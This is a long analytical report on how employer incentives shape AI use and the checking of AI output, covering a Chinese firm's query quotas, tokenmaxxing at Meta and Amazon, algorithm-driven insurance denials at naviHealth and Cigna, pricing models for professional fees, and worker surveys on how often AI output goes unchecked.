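Most people who met the target stopped there. In the months when the target was 200, 12% of those who used the assistant sent exactly 200 queries, and 95% sent no more than 220. The rule gave them no reason to continue, since employees could be fined for missing the target but earned nothing for exceeding it. Many also put off their queries until late in the month. Each working day in the first half of the month accounted for about 3% of the month's queries, compared with 7% to 8% for each of the last few days.

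Gong and colleagues classified 31% of the queries as repeated or off-task. A query counted as repeated if it exactly matched an earlier one from the same employee in the same month. They used a language model to identify off-task queries, giving it the query, the employee's job and the firm's line of business, but not the date or the target in force. Its labels closely matched those of three people who classified 1,000 of the queries. In one off-task query, an employee asked whether cooking fish in an air fryer at 180°C would destroy the omega-3.

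The 31% is only a rough measure of gaming. Someone may repeat a query in the hope of a better answer, although repeats were most common near the deadline. On the other hand, an employee could fill her quota with sensible work questions she didn't need to ask, and the model would count them as genuine.

### What changed when the target fell to 100

After three months, branches told headquarters that employees found 200 queries too time-consuming. Headquarters cut the target to 100 in July without having looked at what people were asking. It announced the change in a memo instead of a formal notice, and some branches treated the new target as binding while others waited for confirmation. Of the 42 branches in the analysis, 19 switched in July and eight between August and December. The other 15 were still enforcing the old target at the end of the year.

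These delays let Gong and colleagues compare changes in AI use at branches that had switched with changes over the same months at branches that still required 200 queries. This is the difference-in-differences method that Agarwal and Ben-David used for the American bank, but with several starting dates. The extra dates can distort the result if branches that switched early serve as the comparison for those that switched later. A second analysis that avoided this gave similar estimates.

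The table shows the estimated change in monthly queries per employee. Employees "near 200" sent 180 to 220 queries in at least one month under the old target.

| | All employees | Near 200 before | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| All queries | −28.7 | −59.3 | +1.4 |
| Repeated or off-task | −26.0 | −39.3 | −12.9 |
| Work-related and not repeated | −2.7 | −20.0 | +14.3 |

The lower target reduced queries by 29 a month, or 30% of the average. The drop is much smaller than 100 partly because employees sent no queries in nearly half of the monthly records. Repeated or off-task queries made up about 90% of the decline. The small fall in work-related queries could be due to chance.

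The employees who had been near 200 also sent 20 fewer work-related queries. They may have stopped inventing work questions to fill the quota, or stopped asking some useful ones. The rest sent about as many queries as before, but more of them concerned work. Perhaps 100 seemed achievable to people who had given up on 200. First-time use also rose briefly when branches switched, which fits this explanation.

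Even people who had tried the assistant before it was compulsory cut their use by about 53 queries a month, and about 38 of the queries they dropped were repeated or off-task. The quota had therefore led people who were already interested in the tool to pad their query counts.

Some gaming continued under the lower target. Of the assistant's users, 11% now sent exactly 100 queries a month, and 18% of all queries were still repeated or off-task. But a quarter of users sent more than 110, so the target mattered less to them.

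### Branches were not assigned at random

Local human resources departments decided when to tell employees about the new target. Branches that told employees early may have had better managers or unhappier staff. The method accounts for lasting differences between employees, but not for other changes that coincided with a branch's switch to the new target, such as a new sales manager.

In their checks, Gong and colleagues found that AI use and sales had followed similar paths in the two groups of branches before the switch. A branch's size and earlier AI use didn't predict when it would switch. When the researchers shuffled the switching dates among branches 1,000 times, they rarely found effects as large as those from the real dates.

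With only 42 branches, though, such checks can miss large differences. Before July, employees at branches that later switched sent an average of 88 queries a month, compared with 67 at branches that never did. About 51% of employees in the first group were active users, compared with 39% in the second. Both gaps are sizeable but could be due to chance. When Gong and colleagues allowed each branch its own steady trend, the estimated drop in work-related queries was about 9 a month instead of 3, and repeated or off-task queries made up 73% of the total decline in queries instead of 90%.

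The main result on gaming is still convincing. In each branch, the cluster of employees near 200 queries moved to about 100 when that branch switched, and it is hard to see what else could have caused the move.

### Did the lower target raise sales?

The researchers had individual results only for salespeople, of whom there were just over 500. Among them, the lower target raised monthly sales by an estimated 7%, with a margin of error from 1% to 14%. These salespeople worked in only eight branches, but leaving out any one branch barely changed the estimate.

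Such a large gain is hard to explain by time saved. The salespeople sent about 30 fewer queries a month. If sales rose in proportion to the hours spent selling, each avoided query would have had to save more than 20 minutes to produce that gain.

Gong and colleagues also report that in months when a salesperson sent more repeated or off-task queries, her sales were lower, by about 0.025% per query. The salespeople sent 28 fewer of these queries, which would account for a gain of 0.7%, a tenth of the estimated 7%. Gong and colleagues suggest that the month-end rush to fill the quota may have done extra damage by taking time when salespeople were trying to close deals. But the branches that switched may also have improved for unrelated reasons. The lower target probably didn't harm sales, but it is doubtful that it raised them by the full 7%.

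The study doesn't show whether employees checked the assistant's answers, because Gong and colleagues could read the questions but couldn't see what people did with the replies. A salesperson who copied a wrong specification into a sales pitch and one who checked it first would both have sent a work-related query, and both might have made the sale. The quota clearly wasted time, but nobody knows whether it made people more careless about the AI's mistakes.

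### Meta and the token leaderboard

American technology companies often measure AI use in tokens, the small units of text or data that a model processes. "Tokenmaxxing" means running up one's token count to look good in the company's statistics, whether or not this helps the work. Gergely wrote in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that developers at Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce were doing this.

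Meta told employees in November 2025 that "AI-driven impact" would become a "core expectation" in 2026, according to a press report quoted by Parekh in *AI*. It also added token use and AI-assisted coding to the hundreds of measures its performance system tracked, according to 龙 in *Meta宣布调整AI绩效考核标准，“刷Token”行为被明确否定*, a Chinese article based on reporting by the American technology news site The Information.

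A Meta employee independently built a leaderboard called Claudeonomics, named after Anthropic's Claude models. It tracked the company's more than 85,000 employees, displayed the top 250 and gave them titles such as "Token Legend" (Munis, 2026). Total use exceeded 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 700 million per employee, according to figures in Roytburg's *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (2026). Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, said that his best engineer spent the equivalent of his own salary on tokens and was five to ten times more productive as a result. Bosworth encouraged this spending, saying to "keep doing it" with "no limit".

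The company then changed direction, as Cornelißen (2026) describes in *Meta streicht den Tokenzähler aus der Bewertung*. The leaderboard closed in April 2026, after news of it leaked. In June, a memo to about 6,000 employees warned that internal AI costs were running into billions. Bosworth wrote in a memo that "token usage alone is not a measure of impact of any kind"; Cornelißen dates this memo to June, and 龙 dates it to April. In early September, Meta told engineers that it would no longer use token counts or AI adoption dashboards to judge their impact. It also removed "usage of AI" from its performance review guidance.

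Meta describes this as a clarification. Its spokesperson told Wired that the company had always judged employees by their contributions and had never used labels such as "AI Native" in reviews. Some employees welcomed the change because they no longer felt pressed to use AI where it didn't help. Both accounts could be accurate, since people can change their behaviour when they only suspect that a measure affects their rating. But the company's account is hard to reconcile with The Information's report that Meta's performance system tracked token use.

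About two dozen employees whom Meta laid off in May sued the company in July. They say that people who were ill or on family leave couldn't build up AI use, and that this put them at a disadvantage. Meta denies this.

Under the new guidance, managers are to consider the quality and speed of an engineer's work and the difficulty and scope of the problems. AI agents already assist with 93% of Meta's code changes, so much of that quality depends on how well engineers check AI-written code. Speed is the easiest to measure, and if managers give it the most weight, engineers will again have little reason to check.

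The pressure to use AI hasn't disappeared either. Gizmodo's *Meta Is Reportedly Sending Mixed Messages to Employees on Tokenmaxxing* notes that Meta has been encouraging employees to try Hatch, an AI agent that uses more tokens than ordinary chatbots. Using it is voluntary.

### Amazon closes its leaderboard but keeps counting

Amazon employees built Kirorank, a ranking of colleagues by their activity on Kiro, the company's AI platform for developers. To climb it, some staff had AI agents carry out needless tasks, Human Resources Director reported in *Amazon shuts down AI leaderboard after 'tokenmaxxing'*. Amazon had told employees that token use wouldn't affect their performance reviews, according to Roytburg, but several said they worried that managers were watching it anyway.

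Amazon closed the ranking in May 2026, telling staff that the ranking had achieved its goal of encouraging AI use. Several employees told 404 Media that they suspected the real reasons were cheating and cost. One admitted to cheating after managers complained that the employee wasn't using AI enough. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, acknowledged that the ranking had pushed up costs and told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI". Amazon said publicly that the ranking had never been a formal or approved tool.

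In October, Amazon published revised guidance for its software engineers, with a memo that Terkowitz (2026) introduces in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*. According to the memo, long-term results are the best way to judge engineers, but they appear slowly and are hard to separate from other trends. Amazon has therefore sometimes used token counts, adoption of AI tools, and the number of code changes and reviews. The memo calls these measures "deeply flawed" and warns against turning them into targets. It tells engineers whose work doesn't benefit from AI to treat this as "a finding, not a failing" and explain why.

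Even so, Amazon still considers the measures appropriate when engineers think about their careers and their organisation's performance. In the memo, it asks managers to find out why the lowest 10% of AI users don't use it more, and whether the heaviest 10% are producing more as a result, as Osmonbekov reports in *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (2026). The memo doesn't state whether the measures count in formal reviews or promotions, as Tilo points out in *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (2026). Amazon also has a target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week. An engineer who reads this could reasonably conclude that low use is still risky.

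### Why employers changed course

Cost seems to have driven these changes more than concern about mistakes. Business customers of OpenAI and Anthropic pay for the tokens their staff use, as The Star's *Tech workers maxed out their AI use* (2026) explains, so the waste appears on a bill. Microsoft has limited how much its engineers can spend on AI, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Tells Engineers ‘Tokenmaxxing Is Not What We Are Optimizing For’*. A spending limit discourages pointless queries, but it could also discourage useful checks, such as having a second AI model test the first one's code.

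Mistakes that employees miss don't appear on any such bill, and other people may have to deal with them. Tobias Lütke, chief executive of the online-shopping company Shopify, had earlier called embracing AI "a baseline expectation" for employees, but in September 2026 he complained that some were sending colleagues "slop grenades", AI-generated emails and code that take more work to review. Employees who do this get credit for using AI but leave the checking to their colleagues.

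### The case for a target

An AI-use target can still be worth having. At the Chinese company, fewer than one in six employees tried a potentially useful assistant when it was optional. Under the 200-query target, about 69% of queries were related to work and not repeated, so the quota may have produced much useful activity as well as waste. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that most people won't try something new without an incentive, though he worried that tokenmaxxing was the natural result of rewarding use. People also need some experience with a system to learn where it goes wrong.

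Gong and colleagues' results suggest setting a moderate target and reading a sample of the queries before raising it. They don't show which target is best, or what would have happened if the company had dropped the target once people had tried the assistant.

Amazon's memo argues instead that AI use correlates well with the results that matter, and attributes this partly to higher productivity on the teams that have adopted AI most fully. But teams whose work suits AI will tend to use it more and gain more from it, so the correlation doesn't show that pushing other teams to use it would help. The correlation may also weaken once people start trying to raise their measured use. At the Chinese company, a salesperson's total number of queries had no clear relationship with her sales. The total combined work-related queries, which were associated with higher sales, and repeated or off-task queries,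 which were associated with lower sales.

### Rewarding use and rewarding speed

Kerr's warning about rewarding one thing while hoping for another applies to both AI-use targets and pay for speed, but they affect checking differently. If a loan officer is paid for speed, time spent checking lowers her pay. A target for AI queries doesn't penalize checking, at least while she has time to spare. If she earns a credit for every query, whether she accepts or rejects the answer, the credit adds the same amount to both sides of the acceptance rule and doesn't change her choice. She could even meet the target by ignoring every answer, which would waste her time but put none of the AI's mistakes into her work.

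A target that counts accepted output is more dangerous. Suppose the bank gives her a credit u only when she uses the AI's answer. Accepting is then at least as good as deciding for herself when

P_AI ≥ P_H − (λ + u)/(γ + β)

The credit has the same effect as an increase in λ, the cost of deciding for herself. If she is right 95% of the time, has $10 at stake on being right and loses nothing by taking longer, a credit of $2 lowers the accuracy she requires of the AI from 95% to 75%. A company that rewarded programmers for the share of their code written by AI would create this incentive, because rewriting the AI's code by hand would lower their score.

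An officer can also be rewarded for meeting both a query target and a volume target. She then has to fit the extra queries into the same day, which leaves her less time to check each application.

Even without an AI-use target, output goals can push people towards AI, and scrapping a token count does not relieve that pressure. In 2025, Amazon engineers said that using AI was officially optional but had become necessary to meet output goals that affected their reviews, according to TechSpot's *Amazon engineers say AI has turned coding into an assembly line*.

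### Mimecast's alternative

Mimecast, a cybersecurity company, has tried not to reward employees for how much they use AI or how much time it saves them, as Stoller (2026) reports in *Why one company won't reward workers for the time AI saves them*. Its managers still consider AI in performance reviews. About half of its employees have set themselves "AI growth goals", such as earning a certificate or learning to build a team of AI agents. Tim Seamans, the vice-president in charge of AI adoption, says the company rewards employees for "the value they create and how they rethink the work itself".

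Employees have one less reason to skip checks if the company doesn't credit them for time saved. But managers also receive regular reports on each employee's AI use and token efficiency, and employees without an "AI-native mindset" can expect lower ratings. As at Amazon, employees may conclude that how much AI they use matters, whatever the official policy.

Mimecast also ties bonuses partly to the whole company's results. This is outcome-based pay, so mistakes that lose the company money can reduce bonuses. But the effect on any one person is small. If 1,000 employees shared a tenth of a company's profits equally, an AI error that lost the company $2,000 would reduce the bonus of the employee who missed it by 20 cents.

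## Case reports from jobs where volume targets meet machine recommendations

Employees who must meet a target for agreeing with an AI are not free to reject its answers, as they would be if the target only measured use. According to internal documents, naviHealth, which manages nursing-home care for American health insurers, told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of an algorithm's forecast. Doctors at the insurer Cigna reportedly took an average of 1.2 seconds to sign off each denial. Both companies dispute critics' interpretations of these figures, and lawsuits over both systems were still undecided in late summer 2026.

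### A target for matching the forecast

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people, and Medicare Advantage is the version that private insurers run. After leaving hospital, a patient may need weeks of daily nursing or therapy in a nursing home, and the insurer must decide how long to keep paying. naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020, manages these decisions for several insurers, including the group's own insurer, UnitedHealthcare.

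An algorithm called nH Predict estimates how many days of care a patient will need by comparing her with a database of 6 million earlier patients. A care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, then follows her progress. The coordinator can approve more days, but only a doctor, called a medical director, can refuse them. naviHealth has about 2,000 coordinators and 122 medical directors, according to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026).

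Ross and Herman (2023), reporters for the health news site STAT, obtained documents listing the coordinators' performance goals. In 2022, a coordinator had to keep her patients' stays within 3% of the forecast, and in 2023 the limit fell to less than 1%. The company adds up the days for all her patients, so short stays can offset long ones. If the algorithm allots ten people 100 days between them, they can stay no more than 101 days in total.

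Even a coordinator who did everything right could miss this target by chance. One coordinator whom Ross and Herman describe had 27 patients, including a man with a forecast of 17 days. If all her patients stayed about that long, she would handle about 580 a year. Suppose the forecasts are right on average, but the time patients need varies around them with a standard deviation of 8 days (an invented figure). Even if every patient stayed exactly as long as necessary, she would miss the 3% target in about one year in 16, and the 1% target in about three years in ten.

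The coordinator was also short of time. Her list had recently grown to 40 patients in one week, and she said it was impossible to process everything correctly for all of them.

A forecast that people use as a target also tends to look accurate. If the insurer stops paying on the forecast date, many patients will leave then because they can't afford to stay, and the records will match the prediction.

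### What the evidence on naviHealth supports

The target is well documented, but most of the evidence about its effects comes from former employees, several of them anonymous, and naviHealth rejects their account.

| Report | Evidence | Company's reply |
|---|---|---|
| The target was 3% in 2022 and under 1% in 2023 | Internal documents | It uses company-wide data and is one of several measures |
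| Staff who missed it risked discipline or dismissal | Former employees | Reviews consider a wide variety of factors |
| A doctor refused care without reading all the coordinators' notes | A supervisor's reply to staff | Doctors learn to read everything, and management knew of no such complaint |
| The forecast led to refusals of payment | Former employees and some patients' records | Doctors apply Medicare's rules and don't use the forecast |

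Amber Lynch, a former naviHealth coordinator, said the company fired her for missing performance goals, including the one for length of stay. But she had also missed paperwork deadlines, so her case doesn't prove that she was fired for missing that target alone.

The central dispute is whether the forecast influenced the doctors. UnitedHealth Group says that medical directors judge each patient individually without relying on nH Predict, but that coordinators use it to help set the dates when they review whether a patient still qualifies. According to Ross and Herman, naviHealth told coordinators to time these reviews so that patients could leave on the forecast date. The algorithm could therefore affect when payment ends even if no doctor saw its forecast.

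In June 2019, a naviHealth medical director cited the algorithm's estimate of 16.6 days when concluding that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, no longer qualified for care. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying on the 17th day. A federal judge later called the decision "at best, speculative". The decision came before UnitedHealth bought naviHealth and before the documented targets, so it shows that a doctor could rely on the forecast without such a target.

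For coordinators, the main pressure was to agree with the algorithm. In the acceptance rule, the target works like a credit for using the AI's answer. Blame was also unequal, as in McLaughlin and Spiess's model of the judge, because managers questioned coordinators who repeatedly sought longer stays and suggested retraining them. Coordinators could also be criticised when patients appealed. Lynch said her supervisor told her she had too many appeals.

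None of this establishes how many denials were wrong. Ross and Herman report that federal records show insurers or outside reviewers eventually overturn most appealed denials of skilled nursing care. But patients who appealed probably had stronger cases than those who didn't.

A US Senate investigation found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The 1% target can't have caused this rise, because it came later. The nH Predict algorithm may not have caused it either, because naviHealth took over other parts of the approval process at the same time. The denial rate also covers stays in rehabilitation hospitals and long-term acute care hospitals, where naviHealth says it doesn't use the algorithm.

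### The lawsuit against UnitedHealth

Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in 2023. In February 2025, a judge dismissed most of their claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. Two contract claims survived, based on UnitedHealthcare's written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make its decisions. That leaves the court to determine whether people or software made the decisions, so a win for the patients wouldn't prove they had needed more care.

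The most useful evidence about incentives may still be to come. In its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over records of how naviHealth had evaluated, paid and disciplined its coordinators and medical directors since November 2017. UnitedHealth had objected that coordinators can't refuse care, so their performance measures couldn't show how doctors decided, but the court found the coordinators' records "directly relevant". UnitedHealth had already agreed to produce documents showing that medical directors' pay doesn't depend on how many requests they approve or deny. Even if that is true, a coordinator under pressure could influence a doctor through the cases she refers and the notes she writes.

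In September 2026, UnitedHealth again denied almost all the allegations (*Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint*, 2026). In May, the court had given the patients until December 31, 2026 to ask to represent everyone affected, and said the case should be ready for trial around December 6, 2027 (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). The trial may be later, because at a hearing on September 1 the judge extended one deadline and asked both sides to propose new dates for the others (*Scheduling Order*, 2026).

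### Cigna's denials in bulk

Cigna's system, PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), is much simpler than nH Predict. After a patient has a test or treatment, software checks whether the diagnosis code on the claim is one that Cigna's policies accept for that procedure. If it is, Cigna can pay automatically. If not, a Cigna doctor has to sign the denial, because insurance rules require a medical review before an insurer refuses a claim on medical grounds.

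In a 2023 investigation for ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, Rucker, Miller and Armstrong reported that Cigna's doctors signed these denials without opening patients' files. "We literally click and submit," one former company doctor told them. Internal records showed that doctors had denied more than 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied about 60,000 claims in a single month.

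300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time at 1.2 seconds each, and would take 20,000 hours at four minutes each. In early 2022, Cigna's internal dashboards listed four minutes for a different decision, whether to approve a treatment in advance, according to an article republished by PNHP, an organisation of American doctors. Some of Cigna's medical directors complained to a colleague that they couldn't do a good job even in four minutes.

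The dashboards put doctors under time pressure, because they could read the file but would look slow if they took too long. The PxDx process, by contrast, let doctors sign without reading. No one can check a medical claim in 1.2 seconds, so a bonus for speed would hardly have made a difference.

Cigna also had little financial reason to ask its doctors to review files more carefully. If a doctor's time costs $150 an hour, spending four minutes on a file costs $10. If the doctor finds that a denial is wrong, the insurer or the employer whose plan it manages has to pay the claim. If nobody reads the file, the patient gets the bill unless she challenges the denial.

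Cigna told ProPublica that its reporting was "biased and incomplete" and that it had built the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings. Cigna describes PxDx as a simple process for common, relatively low-cost tests and treatments, and says doctors can resubmit a denied claim with an updated diagnosis code. Resubmitting would fix a clerical error, but someone in the doctor's office has to notice the error and do the work.

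The records show how fast Cigna's doctors worked, but not how many of the 300,000 denials were mistakes. Some patients probably had tests that Cigna's policy didn't cover, and reading their files might not have changed the result. Others may have had a good medical reason for the test that the code didn't capture. Someone would have to read a random sample of the files to estimate how many denials were wrong.

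Policyholders sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In March 2025, the judge let them pursue claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty, the duty to act in policyholders' interests (Courthouse News, *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims*, 2025). He dismissed their claims for denied benefits but allowed them to try again (Bloomberg Government, *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead*, 2025).

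Cigna later won part of the case. The judge agreed that three of the plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, and he rejected some other claims as too late, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. In August 2026, Cigna and the two remaining named plaintiffs asked for more time (*Joint Stipulation*, 2026). The court had not yet decided whether those plaintiffs could represent other policyholders.

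### Radiologists paid per scan

Some American radiologists earn a set amount for each scan they read. Practices usually calculate this amount in relative value units, which Medicare assigns to medical services partly according to the time and skill they require. A CT scan of the abdomen and pelvis carries roughly eight times as many units for the doctor's work as a chest X-ray, but for any given type of scan, a radiologist gets the same number of units for a careful reading as for a hasty one.

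Suppose, as an invented example, that a radiologist earns $72 for each CT scan and takes 15 minutes to read one carefully. With an AI system that drafts the report, she could glance at the images and sign in five minutes. If more scans are waiting, she could use the ten minutes saved to sign two more reports and earn another $144. Reading carefully therefore costs her twice what the scan pays. Any fixed payment per scan penalizes careful reading in this way when AI makes signing much faster than reading.

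Unlike the loan officers' bonuses, per-scan pay doesn't favour a particular decision, because a radiologist earns the same for reporting a tumour as for reporting a clear scan. But fear of blame could make her treat the AI's flags differently from its clear results. If the system flags a possible tumour and she dismisses it, the flag may remain on record for a lawyer to find. If the system finds nothing and she misses a tumour, she may still be blamed because she signed the report. She therefore has reason to accept flags she doubts and to check scans the AI calls clear. Time pressure discourages those checks, because they take the most time and most of the scans are in fact clear.

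Neither Huang and colleagues' chest X-ray example nor Rosbach and colleagues' countdown experiment compared doctors under different kinds of pay, so neither shows whether per-scan pay leads doctors to accept more of an AI's mistakes. A study could test this by following the same radiologists through a change in pay while keeping the AI system the same, and using later biopsies or expert readings to identify the AI's mistakes.

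### Hourly, fixed and outcome fees

Consultants and lawyers often charge by the hour, which rewards them for taking longer, so AI creates a different problem for them than for radiologists. A firm that uses AI to draft a contract in two hours instead of ten bills fewer hours for drafting, but it can also bill for the time it spends checking the draft.

All figures in this example are invented. A law firm's staff cost it $150 an hour. Drafting a contract takes ten hours by hand or two hours with AI, and checking the AI's draft takes another three. The firm charges $400 an hour, a fixed fee of $3,000, or an outcome fee of $6,000 that it earns only if the contract achieves what the client wants. The contract has a 90% chance of doing so if the firm drafts it by hand or checks the AI's draft, and an 80% chance if the firm uses the AI's draft unchecked. The table shows the firm's average profit.

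| Fee | By hand | AI, checked | AI, unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly | $2,500 | $1,250 | $500 |
| Fixed | $1,500 | $2,250 | $2,700 |
| Outcome | $3,900 | $4,650 | $4,500 |

An hourly fee rewards checking, and rewards doing everything by hand even more, but only if the staff would otherwise be idle. If other clients are waiting, every hour earns the firm the same $250, so it has no financial reason to be slow. Under the fixed fee, checking costs the firm $450 and earns it nothing, unless mistakes lead to refunds or lost clients. Under the outcome fee, checking costs the same $450 but brings in an average of $600. If checking raised the chance of success by only five percentage points, it would bring in an average of $300, and the firm would do better to skip it.

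Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos (2026), in *Pricing Consulting Services in the Age of Agentic AI*, explain which fee suits which work. A client can't see how hard a consultant tries, so she has to pay for something she can observe, such as the hours or the result. In their model, the best contract gives more weight to whichever is the more reliable sign of effort:

weight on outcome ÷ weight on inputs = noise in the cost signal ÷ noise in the outcome signal

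Noise here means variance in a signal that is not caused by effort. If a consultant's results are four times as noisy as her hours, her fee should give hours four times as much weight as results. If AI then makes her hours eight times as noisy as before, because two hours of work might now represent a great deal of analysis or almost none, results should get twice as much weight as hours. When both signals are very noisy, a flat retainer is best under the model, because a variable fee would expose the consultant to luck and give the client little information about her effort.

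AI can also make results easier to measure. If a consulting firm installs an AI agent that detects fraud in a client's payments, the client can count how often it is right. But that doesn't show whether a rise in profits came from the consultant's advice, the client's own staff or the economy. When credit is this unclear, Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos expect firms to combine a base fee with a payment for results. They add that tying fees to measured results may encourage gaming.

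Some firms are already changing what they charge for. McKinsey said in November 2025 that about a quarter of its global fees came from outcome-based pricing. PwC's head of US tax, Krishnan Chandrasekhar, has said that time is becoming less relevant in pricing discussions with clients, and the firm is exploring fees based on value and outcomes. These are the companies' own public statements, and Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos say that their consistency with the model suggests it is plausible but does not test it.

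A fixed fee doesn't always lead to careless work. Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos cite Gopal and Koka (2010), who argue that software suppliers put in more effort and deliver higher quality under fixed prices, because they keep the gains from their own effort. This is most plausible when the client tests the software and the supplier must fix any faults at its own expense, as at Safelite. A strategy report is harder to test, and a client may never discover that an AI system invented one of its figures.

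The firm also earns the fee, while an individual employee does the checking. A consulting firm with an outcome fee might still rate its analysts on how many projects they finish, which would give them the same reason to skip checks as a loan officer on a piece rate. A lawyer with a yearly target for billable hours has a reason to check thoroughly, as long as her clients agree to pay for it. McKinsey and PwC's disclosures about their prices don't show how they rate the people who check AI output, or how many AI mistakes reach clients.

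## What workers say about time, quotas and checking

Court documents and company records can show which targets a worker faced, but rarely why she did or didn't check a particular answer. Researchers have also asked workers directly. In the most detailed survey, people who explained why they hadn't thought critically about AI output mentioned lack of time about half as often as they mentioned trust in the AI.

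### 936 examples of AI use

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 knowledge workers who used generative AI at work at least once a week. They recruited them through Prolific, an online research platform, and paid them £10 each. Six of the seven researchers worked at Microsoft, which sells generative AI tools. About 72% of participants were under 35, and almost all used ChatGPT.

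Each participant described three real tasks, and the researchers kept 936 examples after removing vague and duplicate ones. One nurse had ChatGPT write a pamphlet for newly diagnosed diabetics and checked it against her hospital's guidelines.

Lee and colleagues defined critical thinking using Bloom's taxonomy, a list of six mental activities widely used in education: recalling facts, organising ideas, applying knowledge, analysing, combining ideas and evaluating. They gave participants examples, such as checking the tone of an email or the accuracy of code. For each task, participants said whether they had done any "reflective/critical thinking" and explained their answer in their own words. The researchers sorted these explanations into categories.

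Participants said yes for 555 of the 936 examples, or 59%. Some counted rewording a prompt or adjusting the style of a text, so the figure doesn't measure how much of the AI's output they verified. In their explanations, 125 people described testing output against clear criteria, for example by running code, and 114 described comparing it with outside sources.

### Confidence in the AI and in oneself

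Participants also rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence that the AI could do each task, that they could do it themselves, and that they could evaluate the AI's output. Each extra point of confidence in the AI was associated with half the odds of reporting critical thinking. For someone with a 60% chance of reporting it, one more point would correspond to a chance of about 43%. An extra point of confidence in their own ability to do the task would correspond to about 66%, and in their ability to evaluate the output, about 67%.

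People's general trust in AI made no clear difference once the researchers took these ratings into account. Their confidence in the AI for the task at hand mattered more.

These links don't prove that confidence reduces checking. Someone who never checks the AI's work sees few of its mistakes, which could keep her confidence high. Less checking isn't always a fault either, since people may feel most confident where the AI is reliable. Lee and colleagues didn't assess whether the output was right, so they can't distinguish sensible reliance from overreliance.

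The question about evaluating output asked people to take into account the "time and resource demands" of the task. It is the closest thing to a measure of time pressure in the analysis, but a low score could mean someone had either too little time or too little knowledge.

### Why people checked and why they didn't

The most common reason for thinking critically was to avoid harm, which 116 people mentioned. One was a pharmacist who double-checked her professional development records because an error might lead to her suspension. Another 74 wanted to improve the quality of their work, often because the AI's writing was too generic. Only 13 wanted to build their skills, like the programmer who made sure he understood the AI's solution so that he could solve the problem himself next time.

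People gave these reasons for not thinking critically, or for finding it difficult:

| Reason | Number of people | Share of all 319 |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted or relied on the AI | 83 | 26% |
| Had trouble improving the AI's answer | 72 | 23% |
| Had trouble judging the AI's answer | 58 | 18% |
| Thought the task trivial | 55 | 17% |
| Lacked time | 44 | 14% |
| Used the AI only for a secondary purpose | 14 | 4% |
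| Didn't see it as part of the job | 11 | 3% |

One of the 44, a sales worker, wrote, "I must reach a certain quota daily or risk losing my job". The worker used AI to save time and had little room to think about the result. One of the 11 wrote marketing copy with ChatGPT and left the checking to another part of the team.

Trust came up almost twice as often as time, even though the questionnaire made time the easier answer. Before writing their explanations, people who said they hadn't thought critically saw a list of possible reasons that included "Not enough time in my schedule" but had no option for trusting the AI.

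However, a worker may skip checks because of both trust and time pressure. The loan officer on a piece rate accepts the AI's less accurate answers because deciding for herself would reduce her pay. If a researcher asked why she hadn't checked, she could truthfully say that the AI is usually right. Her answer would count as trust, even though she would have checked without the piece rate. Some of the 83 may be in her position.

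The 14% is also an average across many kinds of jobs. Lee and colleagues don't break it down by occupation, so it could mean that a few people in every occupation feel rushed, or that nearly everyone with a quota does and hardly anyone else does.

Even so, the counts suggest that with extra time alone, a lot of AI output would still go unchecked. People who trust the AI would see little reason to check, and those who can't judge its answers might not know how to. This fits the largest experiment with a time limit, in which people without the limit followed wrong advice about as often as people with it.

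### How often employees skip checks

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, asked employees who use AI how often they had "relied on AI output without evaluating the information". Their University of Melbourne study, which the consulting firm KPMG partly funded, covered 47 countries and more than 32,000 workers, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* page. The headline figure of 66% combines the 24% who had done this only rarely with the 42% who had done it sometimes or more often.

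Only about half of employees said they regularly engaged critically with AI, for example by checking that its output was accurate before using it. Employees with AI training were more likely than others to engage critically (53% against 40%), but also more likely to report complacent or inappropriate use (63% against 46%). The two can overlap, because someone who usually checks can still sometimes skip a check.

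Employees who felt more strain at work reported more complacent use of AI. The correlation was 0.31, so differences in strain account for about 10% of the variation. Strain isn't the same as time pressure, and AI mistakes could cause strain. Employees with more trust in AI engaged with it less critically, as in Lee and colleagues' survey. Almost half of the employees worried about being left behind if they didn't use AI, a fear that employers' AI-use targets could increase.

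Other surveys give quite different impressions, partly because they ask different questions. For *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), the research group Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,106 employed American adults in July 2026. These workers used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with only minor edits. But someone who reads a draft carefully and finds nothing wrong will also leave it unchanged, so this figure measures editing rather than checking.

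The *AI Oversight Gap Report* is by Resume Now, which sells a résumé-writing tool. In its December 2025 survey of 1,012 employed Americans, 40% said they reviewed AI output every time before using it, 25% said most of the time, and 35% said rarely or only occasionally. It is unclear whose habits these figures describe, because 42% of respondents said they had never used AI for work.

Workers appear more careful in a survey by Workday, which sells AI software to employers. According to BetaNews' *Almost 40 percent of AI time savings lost to fixing low-quality output*, 77% of daily users said they review AI-generated work at least as carefully as work done by people, though that could include people who skim both.

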